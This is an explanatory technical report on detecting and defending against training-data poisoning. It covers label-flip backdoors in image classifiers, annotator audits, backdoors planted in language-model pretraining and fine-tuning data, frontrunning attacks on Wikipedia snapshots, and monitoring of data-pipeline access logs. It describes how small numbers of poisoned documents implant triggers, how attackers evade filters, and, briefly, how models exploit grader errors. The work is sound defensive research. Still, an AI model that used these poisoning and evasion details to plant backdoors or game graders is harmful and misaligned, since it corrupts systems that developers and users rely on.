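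For comparison, a model trained on correct labels is 92.6% accurate. Through ordinary error, it classifies 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. The prototype filter therefore removed the truck-to-deer backdoor completely but only weakened the dog-to-cat one.

SPECTRE deletes so many images because it removes 20% of every class, including eight or nine classes with hardly any flips. To catch 90% of the truck-to-deer flips, the prototype score deletes only 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE's 20% cut deletes 8,555. SPECTRE's cut caught about 96% of the flips, so the comparison slightly favours the prototype score. SPECTRE also needs a full training run on the poisoned data first, so filtering and retraining take about 2.0 training runs in total, against 1.08 with DINOv2.

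SPECTRE is much more efficient when it is given the class that received the flips. On dog-to-cat, it finds 83% of the flips and deletes 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is roughly competitive with the prototype score. A team that knows what the class totals should be would have this information, because the cat class would have 1,500 images too many, although Dey and Islam treat it as information that no defender has.

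SPECTRE has failed against other attacks. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found it weak when the attacker poisons more images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it worked on some datasets but couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10.

A team can check the examples it flags instead of deleting them. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, and at least 1,481 of the 2,981 images they deleted had correct labels, because only 1,500 labels had been flipped. At five seconds per image, one person could check all 2,981 in just over four hours, correct the flipped labels and keep the rest.

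### Better detection, worse models

Deleting data based on a score with a higher AUROC can leave a more dangerous model. The table shows the dog-to-cat results when each method used DINOv2 features and deleted 2,728 images.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
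| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The two prototype scores have the lowest AUROC but produce by far the safest models. AUROC compares each flipped label with all 48,500 correct labels, but the team deletes only about the top 5% of the list. With an AUROC of 0.95, a flipped label ranks below about 2,400 correct ones on average. That average could come from a score that puts most flipped labels at the top and a few near the bottom, or from one that puts nearly all of them just below the cut-off.

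AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and separates the prototype scores from the others. It is still an imperfect guide to attack success, which differs by 14 points between the neighbour score and confident learning even though their AUPRC is almost the same. Dey and Islam also note smaller reversals, such as the one between the two prototype scores, but these are less convincing because the trimmed prototype's result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs.

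A filter's value also depends on which flips it misses. A filter that catches 80% of 1,500 flips leaves 300, and 300 well-chosen flips were enough for 55% attack success in Jha and colleagues' experiments. The remaining flips may be less effective than the ones an attacker would choose first, so the only reliable test is to retrain the model and measure the attack's success rate.

### An attacker who knows the check

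The ranking of the scores changed when Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who knew exactly how the team scored labels and avoided suspicious-looking flips. On dog-to-cat, the prototype score found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour score, which had done worse against the ordinary attack, found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour score was also harder to evade, because the attacker could make only 5 flips that passed its check, compared with 579 that passed the prototype check.

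Attack success for the backdoor fell from 94.7% to between 14% and 24%, mostly because the attacker was trying to avoid detection. Deleting 5% of the data and retraining accounted for only four or five points of the drop. Using a score that the attacker hadn't prepared for didn't clearly help. In one comparison, it caught 45% of the flipped labels instead of 28%, but attack success differed by only about two points. The simulated attacker worked under restrictions, so a more capable one might do better.

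### How far the results apply

The study covers one dataset, one type of classifier, one working trigger and one attack size. Dey and Islam tried to predict where their filter would work by counting the source images that would pass the neighbour check under the target label. The count was 0 for truck-to-deer, 72 for car-to-truck, 82 for cat-to-dog and 265 for dog-to-cat. The filter removed the truck-to-deer backdoor and left attack success at about 24% or 25% for each of the other three. A count of zero may therefore mean that the filter will work, but 29 of the 90 possible class pairs have a count of zero and they tested only one of these. Calculating the count also requires correct labels.

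CIFAR-10 may also be an unusually easy test for DINOv2, which was trained on similar web images. A neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Medical scans or satellite images might not form such clear groups, and Dey and Islam didn't test any. A team could first check how often neighbours' labels agree in its trusted baseline data. Trusted data can also help set the cut-off. With 1,000 trusted images and a 5% false-alarm rate, the neighbour score caught 82% of the dog-to-cat flips, compared with 68% under the simple majority rule.

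Checking labels by eye doesn't work against clean-label poisoning, because the labels still look right. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. Their method, SAGE, compares each image with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in attacks without a trigger and discarded less than 2% of the data. But a team can use SAGE only if it has already found a few poisoned examples.

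### Checking annotators

Even if a score is too imprecise for a single flag to prove much, it can identify a bad annotator when the dataset records who wrote each label. In the truck-to-deer attack, the majority rule caught 91% of the flips but also flagged about 3.3% of correct labels. An honest annotator with 5,000 randomly assigned images would have about 166 labels flagged, with a standard deviation of about 13. If another annotator flipped 50 of their 5,000 labels and the rule caught those flips at the same rate, they would have about 210 flagged. That is 3.5 standard deviations more than the honest annotator, which would justify a closer look.

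A more direct check is to mix in images whose correct labels the team already knows. Overall agreement with those labels, like a model's overall accuracy, is a poor test for targeted tampering. If dogs are a tenth of the images and someone using an annotator's account relabels a fifth of the dogs as cats, agreement falls by about two percentage points.

A confusion matrix for each annotator shows much more. Suppose honest annotators call 1% of dogs cats, and 20 of the 200 known images are dogs. An honest annotator would label 0.2 of those dogs "cat" on average, while the compromised account would label about four that way. An alarm at three or more would detect the tampering about 82% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With ten classes there are 90 possible kinds of mistake, so a team that checks them all for every annotator needs a stricter threshold and more known images.

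When several people label each image, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate everyone's confusion matrix along with the correct labels. If π_k is the share of class k, and C^a(k, l) is the probability that annotator a gives label l to an example of class k, then the probability that the true class is k is

P(k) ∝ π_k Π_a C^a(k, l_a)

where l_a is the label annotator a gave. The method estimates the true labels from the matrices, updates the matrices from those labels, and repeats until they stop changing.

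Suppose dogs and cats are equally common. Ana labels both correctly 95% of the time, while Ben is equally good with cats but labels 40% of dogs as cats. If Ana says "dog" and Ben says "cat", the weight for dog is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.19 and the weight for cat is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.024. The probability that the image is a dog is therefore 89%. If Ben were as reliable as Ana, it would be 50%.

The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If several accounts collude, the method may treat their shared answer as the truth and an honest annotator as unreliable. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes a related weakness, which is that people can agree with the consensus for ideological reasons unrelated to the quality of their answers. Using some known answers reduces the problem. *VGGSounder* (2025) fixes the labels of a trusted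 subset during the estimation, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) starts from 400 human labels to judge two language models that act as annotators.

Simpler checks mainly catch careless work. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight people labelled each Reddit post, and the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the others less than 25% of the time. After they replaced those labels, agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one bad batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in another. An annotator who flipped 3% of labels would lose at most three percentage points of agreement and easily pass this check.

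Filtering annotators by agreement can do harm when questions are subjective. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers. The filters often removed honest people with minority opinions instead of spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators for low agreement.

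The team can use an unusual confusion matrix to identify which account to examine and which labels to recheck first. If the team calculates the matrix week by week, it can also estimate when the problem began. The matrix can't show intent, because an annotator who has misunderstood the guide for one breed of dog could produce the same pattern as an attacker.

Dividing the work between annotators also limits the damage one account can do. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, flipping 1,500 labels gave an attack success rate of nearly 100% when the attacker had access to all the images, 74% with access to 40% of them, and 22% with access to 20%. In the last case, the flips made up 15% of the 10,000 labels the attacker could change, which even a simple check of that account should detect.

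## Monitoring data for language models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train it on example conversations, people's choices between replies, and scores from automatic graders. These later stages use labels, so most of the methods described earlier still apply. In pretraining, the correct answer at each point is just the next token, so the text has no label column, and defences that need labels don't work on it. One such defence deletes words that are unusually correlated with a label, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that it works only for text classification.

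### Substitute labels for text

A team can attach its own labels to each document and monitor each label's share with the formulas already described. The most reliable label is the document's source, such as its web domain, because the pipeline already has that information. Other labels come from classifiers that predict a document's language, topic, quality or safety. Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, includes a page only if a classifier gives it at least a 65% probability of being in English, and the quality threshold is different for each topic.

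A label's share of the data can change because the classifier changed. Suppose the English share falls from 60% to 55% while every source supplies as much text as before. The team can run the old and new versions of the language classifier on the same sample of documents. If the new version labels five percentage points less of the sample as English than the old one does, the text probably hasn't changed. Counting the documents each filter removes can also reveal a threshold that somebody edited by mistake.

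Another common measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Text that a model predicts poorly has high perplexity, so a filter might remove it as suspicious. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), such a filter caught only 2.8% of one set of poisoned fine-tuning examples at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is worse than removing examples at random. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A team should therefore count text with unusually low perplexity as well as text with unusually high perplexity.

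Near-duplicate rates can reveal a crawler that fetched the same site twice, or a campaign that posted the same text in many places. One way to measure the similarity of two documents is to list every five-word sequence in each, then divide the number of sequences they share by the number that appear in either. This works poorly for short insertions. If someone adds the same 38-word comment to two different 1,000-word articles, the resulting documents share 34 of 2,034 sequences, or 1.7%, which is below any sensible threshold for duplicates. To find the comment, the team has to compare passages instead of whole documents.

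### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

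The attack counted as a clear success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500. The table shows the results for 250 documents, with perplexity figures from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity by the end of training |
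|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by 260 billion gives the 0.00016% in the last row. The smallest model had by far the largest share of poison and the weakest backdoor, which is hard to explain if the share determines the backdoor's strength. Souly and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much clean text, and the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

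A test on corpus-wide proportions has almost no chance of detecting the 250 poisoned documents. Suppose the largest model's corpus has 260 million documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and a classifier normally tags 0.1% of them as gibberish. The expected count is 260,000, with a standard deviation of about 510. Even if the classifier tags all 250 poisoned documents, the count rises by only about half a standard deviation. Real web data also varies more than this calculation assumes. If the gibberish share moved from 0.1% to 0.101% between two crawls, the count would rise by 2,600 documents without any poisoning.

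Adding 250 documents raises a category's count by at least three standard deviations only if the category normally contains fewer than about 6,900 documents, or 0.0027% of this corpus. Monitoring a category that narrow, such as "ordinary text that turns into random tokens after a particular phrase", means searching for specific content. As with label flips, collecting more data makes a fixed number of poisoned documents harder to detect.

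The pattern held in two other settings. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They also fine-tuned models to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study's models had at most 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the results may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, although further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching one. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed a real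 pipeline's filters.

### From a web page to a finished model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in public web comments would reach a training dataset. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, and ran the resulting pages through Dolma 3's filters.

About 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 typical pages to place 250 documents. The poison explains little of the filtering loss, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%). A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

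Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured that company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about two. Larger models generally kept less of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a different behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens so that a model working as an agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. All later training was clean. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts with one type of trigger and on about 10% with another. Smaller models did so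 less often. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a specific trigger, but neither study tests this directly.

Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. In a single training run, the command then appeared on 1.4% of prompts. The 2025 study got a much stronger result with a tenth as many documents, so its figure of 250 does not apply in every case. Even a filter that removed 99.5% of the poison from a corpus with 0.1% would still leave the smaller dose. Ordinary testing wouldn't help either, because the poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining were within one point of the clean models'.

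### A theory of the damage to ordinary text

If poison reliably made a model worse at predicting ordinary text, a team could look for that damage in routine tests. In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage depends on the poisoned share ε. They measured it on clean text as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

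In their experiments, Δ was roughly C ε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number.

A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A little poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model's error is at a minimum, so a small change in the parameters raises the error in proportion to the square of the change, and so to ε².

Halder and colleagues get other exponents by assuming that the data contains rare, extreme examples. Suppose the chance that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), and training caps each example's influence at a level τ. Raising the cap preserves more information from extreme clean examples but lets each poisoned one do more harm. With plenty of data, the extra error is about

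(A τ^(−(q−1)) + B ε τ)²

where A and B are constants. The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, which gives τ ∝ ε^(−1/q) and an error proportional to ε^(2−2/q). When data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, the exponent is q/(q + 2) instead. For q = 2, these exponents are 1 and 0.5.

The difference matters when extrapolating from heavy to light poisoning. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage 10,000-fold with an exponent of 2, but only tenfold with an exponent of 0.5. However, the exact results are for a simplified regression problem, and Halder and colleagues leave the assumptions connecting it to language models for future work. The theory also doesn't predict whether a backdoor works, so it doesn't explain the 250-document result.

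### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

In split-view poisoning, described earlier, an attacker takes over expired web addresses. The NSA guidance gives the cost, but not how much of a dataset the attacker would control. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Replacing those images wouldn't change the label counts, but checking the images against the curator's hashes would reveal the change.

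Frontrunning poisoning targets sites that anyone can edit and that publish copies of their content on a schedule. Wikipedia releases snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot. Volunteers may soon undo the edits, but the snapshot keeps them. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the open dataset. That is nearly 1,700 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

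Hashes don't help against frontrunning. The false text is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia computes the hash, so a matching hash only shows that the team downloaded the poisoned version correctly. The NSA recommends that sites copy pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before a release. Either measure forces the attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer. A team that downloads snapshots could get some of the same protection by waiting a few weeks and dropping any text that editors have since removed.

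Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to hash, and pages change constantly for harmless reasons. The NSA suggests accepting information from these crawls only if it appears on many different sites, such as the same caption for the same image. An attacker who buys domains would then have to buy more of them, but one who posts the same claim in thousands of comment sections could still meet the requirement.

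### Preferences, refusals and grader scores

Datasets for later stages of training are much smaller and have real labels, but the obvious label isn't always useful for monitoring. For example, when people choose between two replies shown in random order, the left one wins about half the time. Flipping choices at random leaves that share at about half, so the team has to track a property of the winning replies, such as how often they are refusals.

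Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 comparisons concern harmful requests, each with one reply that refuses and one that complies. Annotators normally choose the refusal 95% of the time. If someone flips 50 of those choices to the compliant reply, the number of refusals chosen falls from 950 to 900, a drop of 7.3 standard deviations. A check on all 20,000 comparisons would probably miss the change. For example, if annotators normally agree with a trusted model 75% of the time, 50 flips would lower the number of agreements by at most 0.8 standard deviations.

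Counting refusals by annotator makes the change even clearer. If five people each judged 200 of the harmful requests and one account made all 50 flips, that account's refusal count would be 16 standard deviations below the expected number.

The fine-tuning attack by Souly and colleagues shows why prompt type matters. They included one harmful question with a refusal for every harmful question with a trigger and a harmful answer, so refusals made up only half the answers to harmful questions. A team that expected nearly 100% would easily notice this. The change would also be noticeable in a larger safety dataset. If 1% of the answers to 10,000 harmful questions normally comply, adding 250 poisoned examples raises the number of harmful answers from 100 to 350. To avoid this check, the attacker would need harmful questions that the team's classifier mistakes for ordinary ones.

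Attacks that change a model's opinions are harder to detect because a team may not be tracking the right topic. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised a model's rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. In a dataset of 52,000 examples, 0.1% is 52. If 5% of all replies are normally negative, 52 more would raise the total by about one standard deviation. If all 52 concerned a topic that normally has five negative replies out of 100, that topic would now have 57 out of 152, but a team would notice only if it counted replies on that topic separately.

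Souly and colleagues also review studies that planted backdoors through preference data, including by corrupting the reward model, which learns from people's choices and then scores replies in training. They note that work on this stage often reports the share of poisoned data but not the number of examples. A count would have exposed flips concentrated on refusals, as in the example above, but might have missed flips spread over many prompt types, which could stay within normal variation.

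Grader scores need a different baseline, because they should rise as the model improves. If the average score jumps from 6.1 to 6.6 in a day, the model may have improved, the grader may have started giving higher scores for the same quality, or the model may be exploiting an error in the grader. The team should record the grader's version with every score and keep a few hundred old replies to regrade whenever the version changes. If the old replies also gain half a point, the change in grader explains the jump. If they don't, the team can compare scores by prompt type and read the new replies in the type whose scores rose most.

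### Training data written by other models

Many developers fine-tune on text that another model wrote, and such text can pass on preferences that no reader would notice. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 related word patterns or that another model judged even slightly favourable to the subject. This left answers such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

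Student models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. When asked to name a favourite in the relevant category, three further students trained on pro-Reagan data named Reagan in 6%, 74% and 96% of their answers. Models trained on clean data never named him. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, including having a different model rewrite every answer.

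Counting topics, refusals or answer lengths wouldn't reveal this poison, because the answers don't mention the subject and the dataset is openly meant to contain short answers. Counting the outputs of a weak classifier might work better. Draganov and colleagues trained one to distinguish clean answers from four kinds of poisoned ones. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it is far too inaccurate to filter individual answers. But if its errors were evenly spread, it would label 17.5% of clean answers and 30% of pro-UK answers as "pro-UK". Between a batch of 1,000 clean answers and a batch of 1,000 pro-UK ones, that is a difference of about ten standard deviations. However, the classifier was trained on examples of the poison, which a real team wouldn't have.

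This attack also depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, unlike the backdoors in the 250-document study. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Counts by source are therefore useful because they show how much of the data comes from each teacher model. Capping that share should weaken the attack. However, a trusted supplier that has always provided most of the data wouldn't trigger an alarm.

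### Where to count and where to search

Distribution monitoring suits small, structured, labelled sets such as preference comparisons, safety conversations and graded replies. A team can divide these sets by annotator and prompt type into groups of at most a few thousand examples, where a few dozen or a few hundred bad ones stand out. Some parts of a pretraining corpus are also small enough to monitor this way. If a language has only 50,000 documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.5% of them. These parts need monitoring because, as Graf and colleagues point out, attackers may find it easier to saturate less common languages.

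Counts by source, language and filter are still worth keeping for the rest of the corpus, since they reveal missing datasets and broken crawls. To stop a few hundred poisoned documents, a team has to control its sources and search for specific content. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments or filtering them separately from the main page, comparing copies of a page from different crawls, and treating newly added user text as riskier.

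Searching works best when the poison has a distinctive feature, such as a rare phrase that always comes before gibberish. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was text that could occur naturally, and their poisoned documents read like normal prose. A team may therefore not know what to search for until the model misbehaves.

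## Detecting unusual access to the data pipeline

Adding 250 poisoned documents to a corpus of 260 million barely changes any count, and swapping equal numbers of dog and cat labels doesn't change the class totals. But anyone who makes such a change inside the pipeline has to write data somewhere, and the access log may record that write. That entry is hard to find among the millions that ordinary work produces.

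### Accesses that can change training data

| Access | Possible harm | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing labels | Flipped labels | Labelling tool's log, storage log |
| Writing manifests or splits | Examples dropped, added or moved from the test set into training | Storage log |
| Changing preprocessing code | Labels altered as a program cleans or loads them | Code repository |
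| Changing permissions | A new identity can write | Administrative log |
| Disabling logging, or exempting an identity from it | Later actions leave no record | Administrative log |
| Reading data in bulk | Theft, or preparation for tampering | Storage log |

Bulk reads matter even though they don't change the data, because an attacker may need to read a lot of it to choose effective label flips. The FLIP attack was much weaker when the attacker had access to only a fifth of the images. Bulk reads are harder to notice if many people have broad access. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express) reports that anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see technical details of many company projects.

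### What cloud providers record by default

Administrative logs record configuration changes, such as a new permission, while object-level data logs record who read or wrote a particular file. Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep administrative logs automatically but leave most object-level logging off by default.

*WKLD.07*, a page of security advice from Amazon Web Services, explains that the company's logging service records management events by default, but customers have to switch on logging for reads and writes of individual files in S3 storage and pay extra for it. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, nobody can disable its Admin Activity logs, but its Data Access logs are off by default except for some services of its BigQuery database. Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* says that Azure collects the activity log automatically, but someone has to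 set up resource logs. Microsoft classes reads, writes and deletions of stored files as resource logs.

With these defaults, a team could find out who gave an account permission to edit a label file, but not who edited it.

Cost is one reason to leave data logs off. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy storage bucket can quickly produce thousands of log entries. A training run that reads ten million separate image files ten times each could generate 100 million read entries, while annotators might make only 50,000 label writes a day. AWS and Google Cloud let customers log writes without reads, so a team can record every write without paying to log the reads.

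Google Cloud also lets a team exempt named identities from data logging. Exempting the training job would remove most of the read entries, but an intruder with that job's credentials could then copy the dataset without leaving a record. Adding an exemption changes the project's access policy, so the administrative log should record it, and the team should set an alarm for it.

Object-level logs can also be too coarse to show how many labels changed. If one file holds 50,000 labels, saving it after flipping one label produces the same kind of entry as saving it after flipping 1,500. The team also needs the labelling tool's own log, or a comparison of the file before and after the save.

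### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a list of events that should never happen. A team might raise an alarm when anyone writes labels outside an approved job, edits a manifest after its release or turns off logging. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision cryptographically, so the team could also reject revisions without a valid signature from an approved person.

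Rules work well against known attacks. However, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), it is nearly impossible to write up-to-date rules for every possible attack, because attackers' methods and a company's own systems keep changing. The paper presents a detector that Google has used against insider threats since 2018.

Rules also weaken as people add exceptions. If a nightly backup keeps triggering an alarm, someone may exempt the whole backup folder, and an attacker can then hide files there. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in published collections of detection rules, and that an ordinary program could match 64.1% of the exempted file paths just by choosing a filename. The study doesn't cover the rules that particular companies run. A team can reduce the problem by giving every exception an owner and an expiry date.

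### Comparing an identity with its own past

A per-identity baseline can catch behaviour that no rule forbids. Suppose an account averages 100 label writes a night, with a standard deviation of 20. A night with 1,500 writes is 70 standard deviations above the mean, but 48 extra writes are only 2.4 standard deviations above it, and three extra are 0.15. An annotator who enters false labels instead of correct ones makes no extra writes, so a baseline of write counts would not detect the change.

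A different approach is to score how unexpected it is for a particular identity to perform a particular action on a particular dataset. Let N be the number of events in a trusted period, N_u the number by identity u, N_r the number of events of type r (such as "write to the truck labels"), and N_ur the number of times u did r. If the identity and the type of event were unrelated, the expected count would be E = N_u N_r / N. The score is

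S(u, r) = log₂ [(E + α) / (N_ur + α)]

The constant α smooths the score, which keeps it finite for combinations that have never occurred. A higher score is more suspicious. The table uses α = 1 and a log of one million events, of which 20,000 are writes to the truck labels.

| Identity | Events | Expected truck-label writes | Actual writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 30,000 | 600 | 1,800 | −1.6 |
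| Established engineer | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 6.7 |
| New engineer | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New engineer's whole team | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 11.0 |

With an alarm threshold of 5, the monitor would flag the established engineer's first write to these labels but not the new engineer's. Smoothing keeps the monitor from raising an alarm every time a new account does something for the first time, but it also helps an intruder who has just created an account. Scoring the whole team solves this, because nobody on it has ever written truck labels.

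### Comparing an identity with its peers

Google's Facade extends the comparison with peers. It represents each employee by job type, length of employment and colleagues, whom it identifies through shared managers, meetings, code reviews and cost centres. It represents each document, database table or internal site by the people who have used it before. Facade can therefore score a new employee or document without retraining.

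Two kinds of neural network convert these descriptions into vectors, one for the employee's context c and one for the action a. The score is the distance between the vectors. To train the networks, Facade takes real accesses and creates false ones by mismatching them. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a design document, the false examples pair Alice's context with the design document and Bob's with the budget. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a perfectly trained model of this kind ranks events by their lift:

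lift = p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c))

Low lift is suspicious. Lift is essentially the inverse of the ratio in the score above, without smoothing. Rare use alone doesn't make a document suspicious, because a small p(a) also lowers the denominator of the lift.

Google tested Facade on its own logs. For two weeks, 15 employees played attackers and looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for new hardware or unpublished AI research. Investigators matched 980 logged events to the attacks. If analysts reviewed the highest-scoring 1 in 100,000 events, they would see four of the 980. At ten billion events a year, they would review about 270 events a day.

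Ranking people was more practical. Facade groups a person's similar accesses and adds up the highest score from each group. Adding up every score would mostly find busy people, since 100 similar page views scoring 0.3 each would total 30, while three unrelated confidential documents scoring 0.9 each would total only 2.7. With grouping, the page views count for 0.3 and the documents still count for 2.7. Facade also ignores an access if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. Reviewing ten people a day in a workforce of over 100,000 would have found three or four of the 15 attackers, assuming that analysts recognised every attacker they reviewed.

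These results are impressive, but they concern people looking for secrets, not people altering data. Facade doesn't distinguish reading a document from editing it, and it keeps only one access per person and resource in each two-hour period. An account that wrote 1,500 labels to one table in an hour would look the same as one that opened the table once. Kantchelian and colleagues also acknowledge that Facade can't detect misuse that looks like someone's everyday work, so it would miss an annotator who mislabels assigned pictures. A team could use this approach to find intruders and curious colleagues, but would still need to check labels to catch mislabeling by its own annotators.

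An attacker can also try to make unusual accesses look normal by repeating them until they enter the detector's training data. Facade still detected some attacks at the 1-in-100,000 threshold when its training data contained up to four copies of the attack events. With 256 copies or more, it did worse than random. A model trained a year before the attacks worked about as well at strict thresholds as a new one, so a team can use logs from a trusted period instead of constantly adding recent ones.

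### Sequences and graphs

Some attacks involve ordinary actions in an unusual order. An annotator normally opens a picture and then writes its label, so it would be odd for an annotator to write many labels in a row without opening any pictures. A sequence model learns such patterns by predicting each action from those around it, and flags actions to which it gave a low probability.

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM*, combine a sequence model with graphs. They number eight activity types and encode each activity as 24 × type + hour. If writing a file is type 5, writing one at 3 a.m. has the code 123. The first graph links consecutive activities and activities of the same type, and a second links activities the model has learned to treat as similar. The model hides one activity at a time and estimates the probability that it has each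 of the 192 possible codes.

A graph can also connect identities directly to the data they use. Kantchelian and colleagues describe an earlier system that predicts which links should exist between people and resources, the way a shop predicts what a customer will buy. An access is suspicious if the system predicted that the link was unlikely.

### Results on synthetic logs

Most published tests use the CERT datasets, which are simulated company logs from Carnegie Mellon University with scripted insider attacks. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 contains 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees. Of these activities, 7,316 (about one in 4,500) are abnormal, and they come from 70 employees.

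Yumlembam and colleagues compare their model with DeepLog, which models event sequences, and with LAN and Log2vec, which build graphs of activities.

| Method | CERT version | Attack activity detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | r5.2 | 81.9% | 19% |
| LAN | r5.2 | 96.8% | 4% |
| Yumlembam and colleagues | r5.2 | 100% | 5% |
| Log2vec | r6.2 | 79.2% | 18% |
| Yumlembam and colleagues | r6.2 | 80.2% | 15% |

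The 100% detection rate comes from ten users and 33 malicious sequences. The same test had 17,429 normal sequences, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about 870 false alarms, or 26 for every true one, compared with about 106 on r6.2. The model also uses hand-picked clues, such as visits to wikileaks.org and mentions of "key-logging", which suit CERT's scripted attacks but wouldn't help find altered labels.

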